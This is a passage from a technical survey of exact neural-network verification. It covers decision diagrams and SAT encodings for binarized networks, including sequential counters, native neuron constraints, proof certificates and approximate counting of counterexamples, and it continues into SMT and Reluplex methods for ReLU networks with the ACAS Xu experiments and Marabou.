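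The networks with 784 inputs have some of the smallest diagrams, plausibly because each pixel has less influence. Four flips change a neuron's weighted sum by at most 8, whether it has 100 inputs or 784. With 784 inputs, however, the sums are usually spread more widely, so fewer neurons are close enough to their threshold for four flips to change their output. Fewer combinations of hidden values can then occur.

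These results look less impressive when compared with simply running the network on every input in the region, a comparison missing from both versions of the work. An image of 100 pixels has about 4.1 million neighbours within four pixel flips and 1.3 billion within six. A program that runs a binarized network on a million inputs per second would check the smaller region in about four seconds and the larger one in about 21 minutes, with almost no memory. That speed is realistic for a network with 150 hidden neurons, since a processor can handle 64 binary weights in one instruction. For P9, a network of this size, the diagram method took 24 minutes on average at distance 4 and ran out of memory on all ten images at distance 6.

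For P11, by contrast, compiling was much faster than listing. Compiling the region took four minutes, while listing the about 3 × 10^14 images within six flips at the same speed would take ten years. The diagrams are therefore useful when the region is very large but the network responds to it in relatively few ways. When the region is small enough to list, they can need more time and more memory than listing.

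### More processor cores and the memory limit

The extended version of the tool, BNNQuanalyst, runs on up to 39 parallel workers. Zhang and colleagues tried parallelism at three levels:

- *Single operations.* A parallel diagram package called Sylvan splits up each "and" or "exists". This helps with large diagrams, but with small ones the workers spend too much time coordinating.
- *Blocks.* The tool builds the two halves of a hidden layer at the same time, and does the same with the diagrams of the output classes. This usually gives a further speedup.
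- *The whole network.* The tool builds all blocks at once. No block can then wait to find out which inputs are possible, so the tool has to give up the step that keeps the diagrams small. This brought no improvement.

Compiling P4 for all inputs took 10,947 seconds with the original sequential package, 2,412 seconds with Sylvan on one worker, and 111 seconds with 39 workers. Changing the package made compilation 4.5 times faster, and the extra workers made it another 22 times faster, for a total speedup of 99-fold. On tiny problems, 39 workers were slower than one.

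The extension also tested a partly different set of networks, four of them trained on images of clothing. For 12 networks with ten images each, the results at distance 5 were as follows:

| Setup | Solved | Out of time (8 hours) | Out of memory (256 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential package | 69 | 41 | 10 |
| Sylvan, 1 worker | 86 | 20 | 14 |
| Sylvan, 39 workers | 95 | 4 | 21 |

Going from 1 to 39 workers cut timeouts from 20 to 4, but memory failures rose from 14 to 21, because some runs that had timed out now got far enough to fill the memory. Memory had become the main obstacle for this method at this distance. Wide layers again caused failures. With 39 workers, a network with 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 neurons failed on eight of ten images, while one with four hidden layers of 50 neurons succeeded on all ten.

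### Learning a diagram from questions

Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) avoid building intermediate diagrams, which can be larger than the final one, by adapting a method for learning an unknown automaton from queries. Their program starts with a candidate diagram and uses a SAT solver to check whether the diagram and the network give different outputs for any input in the region. If the solver finds such an input, the program runs the network on further inputs to identify the missing node, adds it, and checks again. When the solver proves that no such input exists, the diagram is correct for the whole region.

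The drawback is the number of solver calls and network runs. According to Zhang and colleagues, building a diagram with n nodes over m variables requires n calls to the SAT solver and 6n² + n·log(m) runs of the network. For a diagram of 12,297 nodes, that is about 900 million runs.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a network from the earlier work, which has 64 inputs and five hidden neurons and distinguishes images of 0 from images of 8. For a test image of a smiley face, learning the diagram at distance 5 took 25,645 seconds, while building it from the blocks took 0.09 seconds. At distance 6, learning exceeded the eight-hour limit, and building took 0.25 seconds. The learned diagrams were often slightly smaller, since they may give any answer outside the region, but this hardly makes up for taking five orders of magnitude longer.

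### Sentential decision diagrams

Another way to save memory is to use a more compact kind of diagram, the *sentential decision diagram* (SDD). An SDD node tests a group of variables instead of a single one, and can have many branches, each labelled with a formula about the group. For a group of two variables, the labels could be "both are true", "exactly one is true" and "neither is true". Every input must satisfy exactly one label, and each branch leads to a diagram over the remaining variables.

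Every binary decision diagram is a special case of an SDD, so SDDs never need to be larger. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) proves that for some functions, SDDs grow only polynomially with the number of variables while binary decision diagrams grow exponentially. SDDs still allow counting in linear time, and computing the "and" or "or" of two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. The proof uses specially constructed functions, so it does not show that trained networks benefit as much.

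In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) apply SDDs to networks whose inputs and neuron outputs are binary but whose weights can be any real numbers. They first compile each neuron into a binary decision diagram, then connect these diagrams into a circuit with the same structure as the network, and finally convert the circuit into an SDD, working from the inputs to the output. One of their neurons is true when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52. This is equivalent to "at least 2 of (A, B, not C)", the same kind of constraint as h2 in the three-input network.

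Most real-valued neurons are not that simple. The general bound for a neuron with n inputs is on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, or about 10^15 for 100 inputs. Whole-number weights limit the possible running sums, as the previous section explained. If the threshold is also a whole number, the bound falls to the order of n·W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Shi and colleagues therefore multiply the real weights by a constant and drop the decimals, which raised the practical limit on a neuron's inputs from dozens to hundreds. The resulting diagram describes the rounded network, so a proof holds for the original only if the rounding does not change any answers. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) also builds diagrams for neurons with real weights, using boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into one.

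With a diagram of the whole network, Shi and colleagues can measure robustness over all inputs, not just around selected images. They define an input's robustness as the smallest number of input flips that changes the network's output, and a network's robustness as the average over all 2^n inputs. In the three-input network, the two inputs with x1 and x3 both false need two flips and the other six need one, so the average is (2 × 2 + 6 × 1)/8 = 1.25. In a case study on handwritten digits, they found that two networks trained on the same data were both very accurate but differed greatly in robustness.

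## Encoding binarized networks as SAT problems

A decision diagram represents a network's outputs for all inputs at once, and wide layers can make it too large to store. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of finding true/false values that make a formula true or proving that none exist. A SAT solver handles one query at a time, using a formula whose length is the sum of the constraints that encode each neuron. For verification, the formula describes the network together with a violation of the property, so any solution is a counterexample.

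### Fifteen clauses for three inputs

SAT solvers usually work on formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). Such a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is an "or" of literals. Below, ∨ stands for "or" and ¬ for "not".

In the three-input network, h1 is true exactly when at least 2 of (x1, x2, x3) are true. If h1 is true, at most one input is false, so every pair of inputs must contain a true one. If h1 is false, every pair must contain a false one. Three inputs form three pairs, which makes six clauses. The neuron h2 has the same clauses with x2 negated, and y needs only three because it is the "and" of h1 and h2:

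| Neuron | Clauses for when it is true | Clauses for when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | ¬h1 ∨ x1 ∨ x2<br>¬h1 ∨ x1 ∨ x3<br>¬h1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3 | h1 ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2<br>h1 ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3<br>h1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 |
| h2 | ¬h2 ∨ x1 ∨ ¬x2<br>¬h2 ∨ x1 ∨ x3<br>¬h2 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 | h2 ∨ ¬x1 ∨ x2<br>h2 ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3<br>h2 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3 |
| y | ¬y ∨ h1<br>¬y ∨ h2 | y ∨ ¬h1 ∨ ¬h2 |

To check whether y can be true while x1 is false, we add two clauses with one literal each, y and ¬x1. The solver then applies *unit propagation*, which sets a literal to true when all the other literals in its clause are false.

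1. Since y is true, the clauses ¬y ∨ h1 and ¬y ∨ h2 make h1 and h2 true.
2. Since h1 is true and x1 is false, ¬h1 ∨ x1 ∨ x2 makes x2 true.
3. Since h2 is true and x1 is false, ¬h2 ∨ x1 ∨ ¬x2 makes x2 false.

No value of x2 satisfies both clauses, so y cannot be true while x1 is false. The argument uses four of the 15 clauses and does not depend on x3.

### Conflict-driven clause learning

Propagation alone rarely settles a question about a larger network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, summarise the search that modern solvers add to it, called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL):

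1. *Decide.* Pick a variable that has no value yet and guess one.
2. *Propagate.* Derive everything that follows from the guess by unit propagation. If no clause becomes false, return to step 1.
3. *Analyse the conflict.* If a clause does become false, trace the propagations backwards to find the guesses that caused it.
4. *Learn a clause.* Add a clause to the formula that forbids this combination of guesses.
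5. *Jump back.* Undo guesses until the new clause forces a value, and continue propagating from there.

The search ends with a solution when every variable has a value and no clause is false. It ends with a proof that no solution exists when a conflict does not depend on any guess.

The question "can flipping x2 change y?" illustrates these steps. The formula contains two copies of the network that share x1 and x3, with x2 true in the first copy and false in the second. Two more clauses, y ∨ y′ and ¬y ∨ ¬y′, require the copies' outputs, y and y′, to differ. Propagation can derive nothing more, so the solver has to guess a value.

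Suppose the solver guesses that y is true. Then y′ must be false, and h1 and h2 must be true. Because x2 is true in the first copy, h2 can only be true if x1 and x3 are both true. But these inputs also make both hidden neurons true in the second copy, so y′ would have to be true. The only guess behind this conflict is y, so the solver learns the clause ¬y and undoes the guess. Now y is false and y′ must be true. Because x2 is false in the second copy, the first hidden neuron there can only be true if x1 and x3 are both true, but these inputs make y true in the first copy. This conflict does not depend on a guess, so flipping x2 cannot change y.

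In a larger network, the solver might have made a hundred unrelated guesses before it reached y. It would then undo all of them in one jump, and the clause ¬y would remain valid for the rest of the search. Without this clause, the solver could repeat the same conflict under many combinations of the other guesses.

The solver keeps the formula, the current values with the reason for each, and the learned clauses in memory. It never builds a table of inputs, a diagram of the function, or the set of hidden values that can occur. Only the learned clauses grow during the search, and solvers regularly delete the ones that seem least useful. This is safe because every learned clause follows from the original formula, although the solver may have to derive some of them again.

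### Counting to 392 in clauses

Listing pairs of inputs works for a neuron with three inputs, but the same approach is impractical for one with 784. The condition "at least k of n" would need one clause for every group of n − k + 1 literals and one for every group of k literals. With 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, that is more than 10^234 clauses.

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with a *sequential counter*. This work introduced the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep neural network. The counter adds helper variables r(i, j), each of which is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. If l_i is the i-th literal, the rule is

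r(i, j) = (l_i and r(i − 1, j − 1)) or r(i − 1, j).

In other words, either the earlier literals already included j true ones, or they included j − 1 and the i-th literal is true as well. The neuron's output equals r(n, k). For h1, the counter has four helper variables:

- r(1, 1) = x1
- r(2, 1) = x1 or x2
- r(2, 2) = x1 and x2
- r(3, 2) = (x3 and r(2, 1)) or r(2, 2)

Each rule takes at most four clauses. Removing the entries that cannot affect the output leaves k(n − k + 1) helper variables. The neuron's decision diagram has the same number of nodes, because both constructions track how many literals have been true so far. A neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 therefore needs 154,056 helper variables and about 600,000 clauses. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) state that a CNF encoding needs O(n) variables and clauses per neuron, but for a sequential counter this holds only if the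 threshold stays fixed as n grows. Jia and Rinard give O(nk), which covers the general case. They also mention a more compact alternative, the cardinality network, which sorts the literals and needs O(n·log²k).

Combining neurons can multiply the sizes of their decision diagrams but only adds the lengths of their clause lists, so ten such neurons need about six million clauses. The formula's size is therefore predictable, but solving it may take exponential time.

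These encodings require every value in the network to be binary. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) point out in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* that SAT-based methods apply only to fully binarized networks, so partly binarized ones need other solvers. Grey-scale images must also be converted to binary. Narodytska and colleagues put a layer in front of the network that turns each pixel black or white. Jia and Rinard round each pixel to a few levels and represent the level by the number of true values in a row of Boolean variables, which suits neurons that only count.

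### The first experiments

Narodytska and colleagues tested a digit classifier with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. These 500 neurons produced formulas with 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average, and the largest had 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. The task was to find a small change to an image that leads to a wrong answer, or to prove that none exists, within 300 seconds. There were 200 images from each of three sets. The table shows how many the solvers settled when each pixel could change by up to 1 or up to 5 grey levels:

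| Images | Largest change | Integer programming | SAT | SAT with split formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 1 | 130 | 180 | 171 |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 125 | 179 | 197 |
| Digits on photographs | 1 | 143 | 191 | 191 |
| Plain digits | 5 | 165 | 191 | 188 |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 170 | 196 | 198 |
| Digits on photographs | 5 | 70 | 104 | 116 |

The method in the last column splits the formula after the network's first block. The solver finds a permitted image and the first block's outputs for it, then checks whether the remaining blocks can turn those outputs into a wrong answer. If they cannot, the solver identifies which of the outputs are enough to rule out a wrong answer and excludes every image that produces them. On plain digits with changes of one grey level, this cut the average time for solved images from 77 seconds to 34, but nine fewer images were solved.

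A larger permitted change does not always make the task harder, because it gives the solver more counterexamples to find as well as more images to consider. Proofs of robustness became much rarer as the permitted change grew. For the digits on photographs, the SAT methods proved robustness for 138 of 200 images with a permitted change of one grey level, at most 21 with three levels, and at most 4 with five.

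### Sharing counts between neurons

Neurons in the same layer often do part of the same counting. In the three-input network, h1 and h2 both count x1 and x3 with the same sign, so one circuit could add up these two inputs for both neurons. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, look for such overlaps systematically. If a group of neurons agrees on the weights of a group of inputs, sharing the count saves

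(number of neurons − 1) × (number of inputs)

counting operations, which is (2 − 1) × 2 = 2 in the example. Finding the largest saving is NP-hard, so they use a fast heuristic that picks good overlaps one after another. Standard tools for hardware design then convert the resulting circuit into clauses.

They asked whether two classes, such as "stop sign" and "priority road", could both receive a high score for the same image. Sharing cut the solving time by at least half in most cases. The clearest gain was on a network with 2,352 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. On a machine with 250 GB of memory, the plain encoding ran out of memory on all four questions about this network, while the shared encoding took under ten minutes for each.

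However, the answer to all four questions was "yes, such an image exists", and finding such an image is often easier than proving that none exists. The largest network for which they obtained such a proof had three hidden layers of 500 neurons. For that proof, sharing increased the time from 31 to 41 minutes, even though it made the formula smaller. For another question about the same network, neither encoding produced an answer within 90 minutes.

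### Keeping each neuron in one piece

Jia and Rinard removed the counting circuits altogether. Their solver, MiniSatCS, stores a neuron as a single constraint, "output equals (at least k of n literals)", and keeps a running tally of how many literals are true and how many are false. Four rules replace the clauses:

- If k literals are true, the output is true.
- If n − k + 1 literals are false, the output is false.
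- If the output is true and n − k literals are false, all the others are true.
- If the output is false and k − 1 literals are true, all the others are false.

In the question about y and x1, both hidden neurons are true and x1 is false. Each neuron's "at least 2 of 3" constraint allows only one false literal, and x1 already accounts for it, so h1 makes x2 true and h2 makes it false. The solver reaches the same contradiction as before from three constraints instead of 15 clauses. It generates a clause from a constraint only when it needs one to analyse a conflict. It stores a neuron with 784 inputs as 784 literals and a few numbers, without the 154,056 helper variables.

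The largest network in their experiments has four convolutional layers, which apply the same small neuron at many positions in an image, followed by three ordinary layers. It has about 62,000 neurons when applied to small colour photographs. Checking robustness took an average of 0.18 seconds per image when each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 255. An earlier exact verifier needed 422 seconds for a real-valued network with the same layers. For the binarized network, 22.6 percent of test images were proved robust, compared with 19.8 percent for the real-valued one, where the verifier reached the time limit on some images. When the permitted change was smaller, the figure was 26 percent for a smaller binarized network and 46 percent for its real-valued counterpart.

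Much of the speed comes from training. Jia and Rinard trained their networks to have mostly zero weights and low thresholds, since a neuron with a low threshold settles after only a few of its inputs have values. The effect was enormous for a large digit classifier, tested on 40 images:

| Training | Average threshold | Solver | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty on high thresholds | 148 | MiniSatCS | over 2,400 seconds |
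| With the strongest penalty | 2.7 | MiniSatCS | 0.005 seconds |
| With the strongest penalty | 2.7 | MiniSat with sequential counters | 0.24 seconds |

Without the penalty, 65 percent of the runs reached the one-hour limit, so the true average is higher. Native constraints made solving about 50 times faster on the easier network, but lower thresholds made MiniSatCS almost 500,000 times faster. That speedup came with a drop in accuracy, from 98.9 to 96.3 percent on the digits and from 54 to 35 percent on the colour photographs. The results show that exact verification can be fast for binarized networks designed for it, but they provide much less evidence about networks trained only for accuracy.

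### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm, but a report of "no solution" might result from a bug in the solver. SAT solvers therefore often write a certificate, a log of the clauses they learned, and a separate program checks it line by line. To check a clause, the program assumes that all its literals are false and applies unit propagation to the earlier clauses. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause follows from them. The last line must be the empty clause, which can never be true. For the question about flipping x2, the certificate has only two lines, ¬y and the empty clause.

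Standard certificates contain only clauses, so MiniSatCS could not produce them for its native constraints. Yang and colleagues solved this by building native neuron constraints into the solver CryptoMiniSat and adding a new kind of certificate line for clauses that follow directly from a neuron's constraint. For example, if h2 is false, its constraint implies ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3. The checker assumes that x1 and x3 are both true, counts two true literals, and finds that h2 would have to be true. Yang and colleagues formally proved the checker correct, down to its machine code. But a certificate covers only the constraints, so a mistake in translating the trained network into constraints could still go unnoticed.

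They tested the new solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, on a benchmark of 960 robustness questions. In 125 of these the network is robust, so the solver has to prove that no counterexample exists. Each solver had 500 seconds and 16 GB of memory per question:

| Solver | Representation of a neuron | Solved | Solved and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | linear inequalities | 123 | 67 |
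| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | native constraint | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat works with *pseudo-Boolean* constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. For h1, the constraints are 2·h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 2·h1 + 1. This form is nearly as compact as a native constraint, and RoundingSat solved all but two questions with it. But checking a proof can be harder than finding it, and RoundingSat's checker often failed to finish in time, so RoundingSat had fewer certified answers than CaDiCaL.

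CryptoMiniSat-BNN was on average 26 times faster than CaDiCaL and 3 times faster than RoundingSat, comparing each pair on the questions both solved. It was also twice as fast as MiniSatCS on the full benchmark. Both solved all 960 questions when they did not have to write certificates. One improvement is its shorter reasons for conflicts. If 400 literals are true and the threshold is 392, any 392 of them are enough to explain why the output is true, whereas MiniSatCS lists all 400.

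The certificates also exposed a bug in the new solver during its development. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites the constraint with negated literals. For h1, "at most 1 of (x1, x2, x3)" becomes "at least 2 of (¬x1, ¬x2, ¬x3)". The code that keeps the tally did not reverse the signs to match. Setting x1 to true could then count in favour of the rewritten constraint instead of against it, and the solver would draw false conclusions. According to Yang and colleagues, this bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

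### Estimating the number of counterexamples

SAT solvers can also estimate how many counterexamples there are. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves that exact counting is #P-hard for binarized networks, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula. Testing random inputs is unreliable when counterexamples are rare. If a region of 15.7 billion images contains 15 counterexamples, a million random images have about a one in a thousand chance of including any of them.

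Approximate counters such as ApproxMC use random XOR constraints instead. Each constraint requires the number of true variables in a random subset to be odd, or requires it to be even, which removes about half of the solutions. The counter adds constraints until few enough solutions remain for the solver to list. If s solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is s·2^m.

In the three-input network, six inputs make y false. The constraint "an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are true" leaves three of them (001, 010 and 100), so the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6, which is correct. The constraint "x1 and x3 differ" leaves four, so the estimate is 8. Because a single estimate can be wrong, the counter repeats the procedure with new random constraints and takes the median.

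The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. The estimate c then satisfies

true count/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) · true count

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Yang and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80 percent of the time. For the roughly 2.8 billion counterexamples of network P11, any estimate between about 1.5 and 5 billion would be acceptable.

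The encoding also has to preserve the count. If one input were compatible with several combinations of helper variables, it would be counted several times. Baluta and colleagues prove that their encoding gives the right number if the counter counts only assignments to the input variables. Their tool, NPAQ, solved 97.1 percent of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each, on networks with up to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons each. Unexpectedly, networks that had gone through two kinds of training against adversarial inputs were less robust than the originals. Baluta and colleagues also counted how often a hidden trigger pattern makes a manipulated network give the attacker's answer. The success rate on test images could differ greatly from the rate over all images with the trigger.

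Native neuron constraints also help with counting. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per question, Yang and colleagues' counter finished 832 of the 960 benchmark questions, compared with 663 for the same method with clauses. For certified counts, the totals were 827 and 41. A certificate must list the solutions the solver found after adding the XOR constraints and include a proof that there are no others. With clauses, each listed solution includes the values of all the helper variables, which makes the files enormous. A certified count is still an estimate, because the certificate cannot rule out an unlucky choice of random constraints.

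In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, counting with decision diagrams was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than NPAQ, and the results were exact. But NPAQ expands every neuron into clauses, so this does not show how diagrams would compare with native constraints. Yang and colleagues compared their native counter with several others, none based on diagrams of whole networks. Without certificates, their counter finished 868 of the 960 questions with a memory limit of 4 GB, while the diagram method had 128 GB.

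## Encoding ReLU networks for SMT solvers

The SAT encodings work only if every neuron has two possible outputs. A ReLU can output any real number from 0 upwards, so a few Boolean variables cannot represent its value. But a ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and one Boolean variable can record which side its input is on. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can handle this combination of Boolean choices and linear constraints because they join a SAT solver, which makes the Boolean choices, to a procedure for a particular theory, in this case linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

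### One equation and one choice per neuron

The encoding gives each ReLU neuron two real variables, z for the weighted sum and h for the output. The weighted sum becomes a linear equation,

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b,

and the activation function becomes a choice between two cases:

- *Active:* z ≥ 0 and h = z.
- *Inactive:* z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

As in the SAT encodings, further constraints describe the permitted inputs and a violation of the property.

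Each weight appears once, so the formula grows in proportion to the network. The number of possible activation patterns grows exponentially, because each of the n ReLUs can be active or inactive, giving 2^n combinations. Fixing a pattern leaves only linear constraints, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. But a solver that tries every pattern has 2^n such problems to solve, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this exponential behaviour also occurs in practice and limits the plain encoding to very small networks.

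Optimisation software can take the same network as a mixed-integer program. A variable q, which must be 0 or 1, then makes the choice:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z + M·(1 − q), h ≤ M·q.

Here M is a constant upper bound on |z|. Setting q = 1 forces h = z, and setting q = 0 forces h = 0. The number of combinations is the same as before.

### Two cases instead of four patterns

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

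- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(−x)
- y = h1 + h2

The network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. To prove this, a verifier has to show that y > 1 is impossible.

The method that takes the least computation is bound propagation, which computes upper and lower bounds layer by layer. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range for y is too loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, when in fact h1 reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h2 only at x = −1.

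Splitting on h1 restores the connection:

- If h1 is active, x lies between 0 and 1, so h1 is at most 1. Then −x is at most 0, so h2 is 0, and y is at most 1.
- If h1 is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0, so h1 is 0. Then h2 equals −x, which is at most 1, and y is again at most 1.

The verifier therefore needs to check only two cases, although two ReLUs have four activation patterns. In each case the bounds determine whether h2 is active, so the verifier never has to split on it. The algorithms below all rely on this effect and differ mainly in how they compute bounds, when they split, and what they record from a failed case.

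### Pulina and Tacchella's abstraction

Pulina and Tacchella (2010) worked with networks that use a smooth, S-shaped activation function, which linear arithmetic cannot express. According to Katz and colleagues, Pulina and Tacchella replaced the function with a piecewise linear approximation and gave the result to an existing SMT solver. The approximation allows every behavior of the real network and others besides, so a proof for the approximation also holds for the network, but a counterexample may be spurious. Running the network on the counterexample shows whether it is real. If it is not, the program refines the approximation and tries again.

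The method worked only for tiny networks. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) gives their size as 6 nodes, and the largest network that Katz and colleagues cite from Pulina and Tacchella's work had 20 hidden nodes. ReLU networks don't need the approximation because they are already piecewise linear, but they still leave the solver with too many activation patterns.

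### Ehlers's SAT solver with linear programming

Most SMT solvers use an architecture called DPLL(T), in which T stands for the theory. The SAT solver handles only Boolean variables, such as "h1 is active", and tentatively assigns them values. A theory solver then checks whether any real numbers satisfy the linear constraints that correspond to these values. If none do, the SAT solver adds a clause that rules out the combination and continues its conflict-driven search. For a ReLU network, the Boolean part of the formula requires only that each neuron be active or inactive, so nearly all the pruning has to come from the theory solver.

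Ehlers improved the theory side with a linear approximation of the whole network, which is useful even before any ReLU has a fixed state. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then the output satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU. In the example, they give h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting. The triangles keep the connection between the two neurons because both upper limits are written in terms of x.

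The approximation still allows values the network cannot produce, such as h1 = h2 = 0.5 at x = 0, where both are actually 0. Such errors can accumulate over many layers, so larger networks still need splits. Before Ehlers's SAT solver makes a guess, a linear programming solver checks whether the approximation still has a solution under the guesses made so far. If it has none, the program looks for a small set of constraints that contradict each other, so that the learned clause includes only the guesses involved in the contradiction. The program also infers the states of other neurons from those already fixed.

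The triangles are tighter when l and u are closer together. Ehlers therefore starts with simple bounds, then minimises and maximises each neuron's value subject to the approximation, and uses the results to build a tighter approximation. The method also handles max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image classifiers.

### Reluplex and late splitting

Katz and colleagues instead changed the linear solver itself. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, keeps a current value for every variable and allows some to be out of bounds while it searches. It repeatedly picks an out-of-bounds variable and adjusts it, rewriting the equations where necessary so that they continue to hold. Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") also lets a neuron's z and h temporarily violate the ReLU constraint, and repairs them in the same way.

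Their worked example uses the equations of the small network above, with x between 0 and 1 and the output required to be between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0.

1. The output y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h1 + h2, so h1 rises to 0.5.
3. The first neuron has output 0.5 but weighted sum 0, which violates the ReLU. Its weighted sum rises to 0.5.
4. That sum must equal x, so x rises to 0.5.
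5. The second neuron's weighted sum must equal −x, so it falls to −0.5. Its output of 0 is already correct.

Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex found it without deciding in advance whether either ReLU was active.

Repairs can also repeat endlessly, so Reluplex splits on a neuron after repairing its ReLU five times. This guarantees that the search ends, and it concentrates the splits on the neurons that need repeated repairs. Reluplex also derives tighter bounds from the equations, which can fix a ReLU without a split. It can derive bounds from the property too. In the query y > 1, h1 is at most 1, so h2 must be greater than 0 and therefore active. By the same argument h1 must be active, but x and −x cannot both be positive, so the query has no solution. In experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs fixed all the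 others.

When bounds contradict each other, Reluplex jumps back to the split that caused the contradiction, much as a SAT solver does. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and rounding errors mean its proofs are not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

### The ACAS Xu experiments of 2017

The test case was an early prototype of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. Its designers had first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest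 score. One advisory, "clear of conflict", means that the aircraft can stay on course.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the optimisation package Gurobi solved three. Gurobi took about a second on queries that required no splitting and timed out on the others. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison did not test how well the solvers prove that no solution exists.

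The main experiment checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on one:

| Property | Result | Total time (hours) | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 | 1,522,384 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 | 372,903 |
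| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for 1 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 50 | 548,496 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |
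| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | refuted for 1 | 11 | 116,697 |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | proved for 1 | 28 | 227,002 |
| Far-away intruder, on a different network: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 combinations of property and network in about ten days of computing time. The 35 refutations of the second property showed acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The counterexample after "weak left" showed a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table, as had also happened in simulations.

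The numbers of splits were tiny compared with 2^300, and the nested splits went no deeper than 69 on average for any property. The running time still depended heavily on the range of inputs. Proving local robustness around one test point took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, and 14,560 seconds for 0.1, about 2,400 times as long as for 0.01.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) report in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the verifier nnenum settled all 186 queries of the standard ACAS Xu benchmark in at most 15 minutes each. The "strong left" property in the table is the one that Jia and Rinard checked on a grid for networks with a rounding layer.

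### Marabou and partly binarized networks

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keeps the repair-and-split search and adds stronger bounds, more activation functions and parallel solving. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes these parts and extends Marabou to the partly binarized networks that SAT encodings cannot handle.

*Symbolic bound tightening* is one way to get better bounds. Marabou propagates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network as linear expressions in the inputs, and substitutes the input ranges only at the end. If a neuron lies between 5·x1 − 2·x2 + 3 and 3·x1 + 4·x2 − 1, with x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1, its value is between −4 and 9. This takes less computation than running a linear programming solver twice for every neuron, and it can still cancel terms that numeric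 bounds treat as independent.

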